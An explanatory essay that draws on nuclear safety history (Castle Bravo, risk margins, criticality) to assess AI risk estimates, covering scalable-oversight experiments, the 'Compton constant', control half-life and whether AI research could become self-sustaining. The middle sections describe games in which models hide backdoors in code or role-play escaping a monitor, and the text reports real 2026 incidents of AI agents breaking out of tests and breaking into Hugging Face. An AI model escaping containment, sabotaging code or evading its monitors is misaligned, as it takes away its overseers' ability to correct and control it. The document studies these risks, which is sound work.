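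The test organizers did allow a margin on the yield itself. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), describes a telegram of 18 February 1954 that gave the designers' upper limit as about 15 megatons, a figure "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations." The task force based its protection of personnel on the maximum yield and its protection of equipment on the most probable yield. The previous December, William Ogle, who led its scientific group, had set the distances for aircraft using his own limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

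A margin on the outcome can cover errors from any source, including a reaction nobody has thought of, if the total error is small enough. The designers' limit was only just high enough, since the actual yield was right at that limit.

It did not protect the people downwind. Fallout reached three inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 residents. It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the design yield, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud of similar size. The winds over Bikini also differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within normal forecasting error but in the wrong direction. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency,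 so their history is not disinterested, but the telegram and the cloud measurements support it. The islanders' safety depended on a separate prediction of where the fallout would land, and a margin on the yield could not make up for errors in that prediction.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who were then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, use Bravo to make a general argument about small calculated risks. For the ignition report, which called the disaster impossible, the only risk left was that its argument was flawed. A report that gives a small probability leaves some risk even if its argument is sound, so the formula needs another term. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

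P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers cases where it is flawed.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, and a reader keeps the two figures from the ignition example: one in a thousand for a flawed argument, and one in a thousand for catastrophe if it is flawed. Then

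P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the calculated risk even smaller would change nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its new collider would produce a disastrous black hole. With the same two doubts, the answer would still be one in a million.

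One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but its arguments fail too. A safety analysis for an American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

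Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to find where it might fail. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars probe through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Ord and colleagues class Bravo as a failure of the model, citing the lithium-7 explanation. Bates and Chadwick have undermined that explanation, but the classification is probably still correct, since a poor description of how the bomb's materials behave would also be a fault in the model.

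P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is the number that people can most reasonably dispute. It is roughly the chance a well-informed person would have given before hearing the argument. Most mistakes in a safety report don't make the feared event likely, and someone who already finds the danger far-fetched could put this number at one in a billion, which would make the second term almost zero. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the number should be for the CERN collider. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the number would have to be below 0.15%. They think a claim that low needs its own argument.

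Uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The formula does not make every risk unacceptable, because a second argument can help a lot. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, this lowers the total risk to about two in a billion. As with double contingency, the benefit depends on independence, because two arguments that share a wrong assumption can fail together.

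The formula matters much less when the calculated risk is large, because a one-in-a-million correction makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to treat warnings of catastrophe, points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Such estimates may be badly wrong in either direction. The argument is strongest against someone who claims to have calculated that an AI system is safe to one part in a million or a billion.

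### Lessons for AI

Toby Ord (2022) returned to the subject in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report on what the bomb's history offers developers of AI and other powerful technologies. He treats the wartime projects as a natural experiment, since all five major powers tried to build a bomb. He warns against applying the history directly, because today's developers are mostly companies and the world is not at war. Some of his episodes show how long experts can share a mistake. For two years the American project did not realize that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, until British scientists told them. The British had worked on the problem separately, so in the formula's terms their work was a second argument with independent flaws.

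In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026), a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, compares Bravo with the ignition calculation and is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen. He takes Bravo as a warning of unsuspected dangers in nature, and he expects that AI which speeds up science will uncover them faster than institutions can respond. He relies on the lithium-7 story, although his broader point doesn't need it. His comparison is also a little unfair to the bomb's designers, because the ignition report gave a worst-case bound, whereas the 6 megatons he cites was a best guess. The designers' upper limit of about 15 megatons is the fairer comparison, and Bravo's yield only just stayed within it.

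In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, and they compare it with a nuclear reactor. Reactors are hard to control because a chain reaction is fast, feeds on itself and leaves only a narrow margin between normal operation and a runaway reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have the same properties, but its developers to lack the theory that reactor engineers have. The comparison gives good reasons to expect trouble, but it cannot show how close the trouble is. Fermi knew how far his pile was from the prompt threshold because he could measure k, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no equivalent quantity for AI.

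More comparisons appeared in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises the physicists of 1942 for working on the ignition problem until they had enough evidence to decide, and asks people who warn of AI catastrophe to be as disciplined. But the physicists exaggerated every doubtful danger, so that safety was what had to be proved. Applying the same discipline to AI would mean asking at least as much of people who say a system is safe as of people who warn of catastrophe.

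War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* argues that AI models as dangerous as some experts claim would need "surety", the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. It adds that companies, however, make their money by distributing these models widely. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that since state control did not prevent nuclear accidents, regulation and international cooperation would not do much for AI safety either. The criticality record contradicts this, since Daghlian and Slotin died before there were any criticality standards, and the accident rate fell about tenfold once plants had standards and specialist staff.

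A more basic objection to all these comparisons is that nuclear physics deals in constants that anyone can measure again, whereas a new AI model can behave differently from the one tested last month. After Bravo, Los Alamos needed only four months to estimate the lithium-7 cross section to within 10% of today's value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a related objection, that AI risk lacks the objective probabilities available to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It replies that the difference is one of degree, because those engineers had no large trials either and people often have to decide on rough expert judgement. That is a fair defence of acting on a warning, but calculating a margin requires a quantity that stays the same from one experiment to the next.

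Others object that governments ran the nuclear projects. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the crucial difference, since the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than AI components, and that private companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it.

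These are good reasons to think nuclear-style control would be harder to impose on AI, but state control did not guarantee safety. Seven of the 22 process accidents happened at Mayak, which the Soviet state owned. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the 22 happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments put production first. Private plants under state supervision also had accidents. A uranium recovery plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, had been running for 131 days without a visit from a regulator when it had its accident in July 1964.

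## The Compton constant: estimating the probability of losing control of AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Most probabilities quoted for it are personal guesses. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work towards an estimate based on experiments. The group was three MIT graduate students and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

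They studied scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Many AI companies hope to control future systems this way, but their arguments have mostly been qualitative. Regulators set numerical limits on failure for aircraft and reactors, and the group wanted to estimate how often oversight would fail.

### Scoring guards and opponents

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between two players. A guard tries to keep a stronger opponent in check, and the opponent tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles many times and ends up with two scores, one as guard and one as opponent. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' scores sets the odds:

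P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

D is the opponent's score minus the guard's. When the two are evenly matched, D is 0 and the guard wins half the time. A guard 200 points weaker wins 24% of the time. At 400 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10), so the guard wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1%. At 800 points, the guard wins 1 game in 101.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to everyone's score would change nothing. No particular score marks the point where a system becomes dangerous, whereas the multiplication factor k has such a point, at 1, by definition.

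To say anything about future models, the group had to relate skill in a game to general ability. For general ability they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They propose a relationship in three parts. Below a certain general ability a model can't play the game at all, and its game score stays at a floor. Above that level the score rises in a straight line:

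game score = floor + slope × (general score − general score at which play begins).

Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows and its score levels off, as it would for a perfect player of tic-tac-toe.

The slope determines how much a gain in general ability improves a model's performance in the game. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 400 points of general ability gains 200 in the game, which roughly triples its odds of beating a fixed rival. With a slope of 2, it gains 800 points in the game, and its odds rise a hundredfold.

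The group first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns counting off one to four numbers and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results showed all three parts: weak models often broke the rules, middling ones improved steadily, and strong ones played perfectly. A few models did not fit the line, perhaps because Arena voters had rewarded a pleasing style rather than intelligence.

### Four games

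Four other games serve as proxies for real oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the guards) try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a deliberate fault in a working program, and the guard decides whether anyone has tampered with it. In Wargames, a role-play about a fictional AI company, one model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and declares a winner.

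The group's summary for a general audience, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists 14 models with Arena scores from 1103 to 1377. The fitted lines differ a good deal between games. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, although on one of the four question sets neither role improved much. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, both roles improved, but guards improved faster than their opponents.

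Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern. Opponents' performance rose quickly with capability, while guards' performance rose very little, which is the worst combination for an overseer. Stronger opponents did better because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because they were better at hiding one from a given guard.

### Chains of overseers

An overseer much weaker than the model it oversees usually fails. Nested oversight is meant to avoid this by working in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each stage succeeds.

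Let G be the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final target, and let D now be the gap between those two in the game itself. If both roles have a slope of 1 and the chain has n equal stages, the opponent's lead at each stage is D − G + G/n. The chance that the whole chain holds is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]ⁿ.

Suppose that the target is 400 points ahead on both scales. One stage succeeds 9.1% of the time, as before. With two stages, the opponent leads by 200 points in each, so the guard has a 24% chance of winning each stage, and the chance of winning both falls to 5.8%. In this game, a guard and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, so a guard is likely to lose to any stronger opponent, and a longer chain adds more stages that it is likely to lose.

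If the game favours guards enough that the same starting guard is an even match for a target 400 points above it in general ability, one stage succeeds half the time. With two stages, the guard in each has a 200-point advantage and wins about 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. A third stage would lower this to 55.7%.

Chains can help only where a guard beats an opponent of equal general ability. In games that favour guards very strongly, the best number of stages approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one stage for every 174 points of G. Under favourable conditions, a chain can raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. The analysis covers only equally spaced stages, and a chain with better spacing might do somewhat better.

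### Success against a target 400 points stronger

Engels and colleagues then applied the chain formula to their fitted lines, using the best number of stages for each game. The abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives these success rates for a target 400 Arena points above the starting guard.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
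|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guards | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponents | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. According to the group's summary, success in these games falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. This is hard to believe for Debate, because a coin toss would still be right half the time however capable the debater was. The near-zero figure presumably comes from extending a fitted line beyond the range where it describes the game.

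Even the 400-point results are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. A 400-point gap is 46% beyond the tested range, and criticality analysts would call even 10% a large extrapolation. The extrapolation matters most for Backdoor Code, because even the strongest opponents in the experiments barely beat the weakest guards half the time. The 10% success rate therefore depends heavily on the opponents' steep line continuing upwards past the last data point.

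The rules also affect the results. Engels and colleagues say that changing the number of players in Mafia could alter the slopes. In Wargames, they kept trying to make escape harder, but the AI still escaped often. They warn against drawing any conclusion from this, because planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The slopes are probably more informative than the success rates because they show which kinds of oversight improve as models do. A developer could use them to choose between methods without believing any of the percentages.

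### The Compton constant and the control half-life

The group hopes others will repeat the exercise with oversight methods that developers plan to use. The failure rate of the best chain would then be an estimate of the Compton constant, which they define as the probability that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, escapes human control. The name comes from Arthur Compton's remark about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They call the story apocryphal and give his figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the 3 in a million in Pearl Buck's account.

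The Compton constant covers a single attempt at oversight. Developers will presumably keep building new systems, each of which needs overseeing in turn. If every attempt has the same probability p of ending human control for good, and there is one attempt every τ years, the probability of still being in control after t years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

The control half-life is the time it takes for this to fall to one half:

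half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

(The October 2025 text of the paper has a stray minus sign in the first formula and omits the second logarithm from the other.) With a 10% risk once a year, the half-life is 0.693/0.105, or 6.6 years. Cutting the risk to 1% a year would lengthen it to 69 years. Keeping the risk at 10% but taking it only every second year would double the half-life to about 13 years, so policies that slow releases could delay a loss of control even if they made no single release safer. At Debate's failure rate of 48.3%, the half-life would be about one release.

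If p is constant, humans always lose control eventually. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, describes a similar claim by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

But p need not stay constant. If the risk were 10% in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of never losing control would be about 81%. The risk could also rise if new models pulled further ahead of their overseers. The four games don't show whether p is more likely to fall or rise, and the half-life depends entirely on how it changes.

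### How Tegmark reached 90%

In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He urged companies to do the same, saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for international safety rules.

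Tegmark explained the 90% figure in November 2025, in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a podcast debate with a former White House adviser on AI. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said he and his students had analysed the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence, and that "in our most optimistic scenario" it fails 92% of the time. He put the probability of losing control at over 90% until somebody published a better idea.

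The 92% figure appears in neither the October 2025 text of the paper nor the conference abstract. At a gap of 400 points, Debate fails about 48% of the time, the lowest rate of the four games. The other three fail between 86.5% and 90.6% of the time, so a figure of around 90% is fair for those three but not for Debate. Tegmark may have meant a wider gap, at which Debate would also fail more often, but he did not say so.

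His 90% figure also assumed no regulation at all, he told Ball, a condition the headlines left out. He said he was quite optimistic because he expected both China and the United States to stop anyone from building systems they could not control. The figure is his forecast for an unregulated race, but the games do not model regulation or a race, so he must have supplied those parts himself.

A bigger gap in the calculation is that the researchers told every opponent in the four games to try to win. The resulting failure rate is the chance that oversight fails if the AI is hostile, but the probability of losing control also depends on how likely the AI is to be hostile. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to write, distinguishes whether a system could undermine control from how often it would choose to, and researchers have to assess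 both. If a quarter of systems are hostile and oversight fails against 90% of those, the risk from each system is 22.5%. The quarter is an invented figure, but any fraction below one would lower the estimate.

Using prompting could make the results wrong in either direction. Engels and colleagues could not retrain the proprietary models, so they told ordinary models to behave deceptively. They acknowledge that truly adversarial models might be more capable, which would make real oversight harder than it was in the games. On the other hand, a model can escape more easily in a fictional scenario than from a real data centre, especially when another language model decides whether its plan worked.

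The estimate also assumes that the stages of a chain are independent. Double contingency needs only one of its barriers to hold, but a chain of overseers needs every stage to hold, so a common cause can help. If two stages with a 76% chance each always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 76% of the time rather than 57.7%. But the experiments tested only one stage, and it isn't obvious how the stages would connect. A guard wins at Backdoor Code by catching its opponent sabotaging a program. Someone would have to make that opponent trustworthy before using it as a guard, and none of the four games tests whether anyone can.

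The Arena scale is also hard to extend to superintelligence. The scores come from people's votes, which become less informative once voters can no longer tell which of two answers is better. No human played guard in the experiments, so the results don't show how many points would separate people from a superintelligent system. Without that number, nobody can look up the Compton constant on the fitted lines. The experiments used models available in early 2025. Later models are far more capable, and anyone with access to them could check whether they still follow the same lines.

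Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed arguments is useful here, though it works in the opposite direction from the nuclear cases. Suppose a reader gives the games one chance in five of being a good guide to reality, and would otherwise have put the risk of losing control at 10%. Then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A calculation with weak support should move this reader from 10% to 26%, not to 90%, and it would move someone who started at 80% to 82%. Both results depend mostly on what the reader believed beforehand.

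Engels and colleagues are more careful than Tegmark has been in interviews. They call their work a small first step and explicitly leave open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world. Tegmark's challenge to his critics is still reasonable, because the failure rate of nested oversight matters a great deal when companies rely on it, and he and his students have at least published a method that others can criticize.

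### Other estimates

In the debate, Ball put the probability that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at 0.01%, nine thousand times lower than Tegmark's estimate. The host of The Cognitive Revolution notes that Ball later wrote he had made up the number on the spot because he does not think the concept is serious.

Ball's arguments deserve more attention than his number. He expects that a company whose model seemed able to overthrow the government would not release it and would call the authorities. He also objects to asking companies to prove a negative. He points out that aviation regulators ask for evidence about particular components, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and about how the manufacturer manages risk, rather than proof that a plane won't crash. Tegmark replied that governments still want to know how many hours a plane flies between failures.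 Both are partly right, but engineers can estimate a plane's failure rate partly from its components, and nobody has yet agreed what the components are for AI.

Most other well-known estimates lie between these two. Engels and colleagues cite a probability of 10 to 20% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They count Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, among those who consider loss of control the default outcome. The November 2026 Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Hinton puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. The two statements are compatible, since people could lose control of AI and survive.

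Tegmark has since used softer language. In September 2026 he put the probability of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%", again assuming a completely unfettered race, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This is consistent with his earlier figure of 90%, so he may not have changed his mind.

Averaging these numbers would make little sense because they refer to different events, periods and conditions. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components of loss of control and describes the probability as indeterminate. It still recommends more work on measurement, which would reduce the danger of both overreacting and doing nothing.

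The Singapore report asks researchers to try to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed, which is a more modest goal than estimating a single constant. The guard-and-opponent games are a crude version of this, and companies could run better ones on their own systems. No company had published a Compton constant by July 2026, according to *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026), but a commentator's newsletter is not a strong source for a claim about the whole industry.

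Real incidents have begun to provide evidence that role-play can't provide. CBS News mentions the OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, which shows that containment can fail outside role-play. Estimating a failure rate from such incidents would also require counting the tests in which containment held and determining whether the model tried to escape in each one.

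## Calculating whether AI research becomes self-sustaining

How far future AI systems surpass their overseers depends partly on whether AI takes over AI research, because each better system would then help build the next. Economists have worked out when such a loop would speed up on its own. Their condition resembles the one for nuclear criticality in that it compares a single number, r, with a threshold of 1.

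### Turing's pile and Good's machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, and an idea to a neutron entering from outside, when answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they received, and that a few were supercritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He had no way of counting ideas, and he classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

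The statistician I. J. Good (1966) applied the idea of a chain reaction to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

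Good's conclusion needs a further step, because progress can slow down even if every machine is better than its predecessor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and that a shortage of some other input could also stall the loop. Whether Good was right therefore depends on how fast the machines improve compared with how fast the problems get harder.

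### The threshold at r = 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the competition between the two with a toy example. In the example, AI does all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers.

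If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the requirement then keeps growing by half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, which is physically impossible, so the example must break down before then.

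The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles each time. Forethought expresses this through r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done. Each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. At r = 1 the interval never changes. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 19% more. As with k, small differences compound. By the eleventh doubling, the interval is 31% of its original length in the first case and almost six times its original length in the second.

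The full equation comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

rate of improvement in A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds things up. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ divided by β, that means r greater than 1. The simple formula for doubling times sets λ to 1.

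The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. If the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months. With the same r but λ = 1, it would take about 23 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the factors that slow research.

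### Published estimates

Ideas also get harder to find for human researchers, so economists can estimate r before research is fully automated. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in AI, did this for several fields in 2024, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimates of r included 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization.

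Forethought gave most weight to computer vision. It raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because Epoch AI's figures omit improvements made after a model's main training and don't fully count new capabilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware had been growing throughout the period the data covers. Both adjustments are reasonable, but each is about as large as the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

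In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted the published authors in each field. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. They found the data weak and concluded that only targeted experiments would settle the question.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate. Tadepalli objects that the usual model assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under that model, for example, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the output from each unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires a return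 above 1 on both.

For efficiency, he divides an annual growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate in research staff of 0.86 (both on a logarithmic scale) and gets a return of 1.07. This means each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the loop. For capability, he uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. After removing the contribution of growing computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

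| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Forethought | Several fields, adjusted for fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

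A criticality analyst has to show that k is below 1 even after allowing for every known uncertainty. Nobody could do that for r, because every range in the table extends above 1. All but one also extend below 1, so the data don't show that an explosion would happen either. In Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws, which he says is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

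The estimates also share data. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that their model and Forethought's earlier one both rely heavily on Epoch AI's figures, so agreement between the two models is weak confirmation. Nearly all the estimates measure how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a trained model.

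### Computing power and delay

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which take computing power. If the supply of computing power is fixed, a growing workforce could end up waiting for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their measure, a value above 1 means labour can make up for scarce computing power, and a value below 1 means the scarcity eventually caps research, however many researchers there are.

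They got both answers, depending on how they measured computing power. The value was 2.58 when they used total computing power, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Negative values are impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all. The second result depends on the rough assumption that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

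The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments sometimes can. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But this reduction disappears if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models and those models grow as algorithms improve.

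Delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction enough for people to control it, but they don't change the threshold at which it sustains itself. In AI research, the time needed to train a new model is a closer match to them than a shortage of computing power, which can stop the research loop from sustaining itself at all, much as cadmium does in a pile. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the training delay explicitly. Its "recursive reproduction number" divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

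However much effort a company adds, a gain cannot multiply by more than this number in each cycle. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle lasts three months, a gain takes at least 11 months to double. If a cycle lasts one month, the gain could double in under four months. Reactor operators cannot change their delay, because it is set by the decay of fission fragments, but AI companies have good reason to shorten their cycles. Forethought describes how they might do this, for instance by using a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

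### The evidence in 2026

AI companies have not yet fully automated their research, so r does not yet describe it. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's partly automated loop already sustains itself. In their analysis, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

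Google DeepMind's own October figures also suggest that the loop is weak. The company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and people still chose research directions and diagnosed failed training runs.

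The report also tracked an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The later rate was about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but a few months of noisy data cannot rule out a speed-up of that size.

In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, with speeding up the company's progress (Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026)). He gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026)). His remarks may not contradict the October report, because the company had released newer models since then and because, as METR's researchers point out, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback at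 all while others reserve it for fully autonomous research. The October report is the better evidence because it gives numbers and because Kavukcuoglu was also promoting his products.

Other companies have published signs of rapid automation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, which could increase without leading to faster discoveries.

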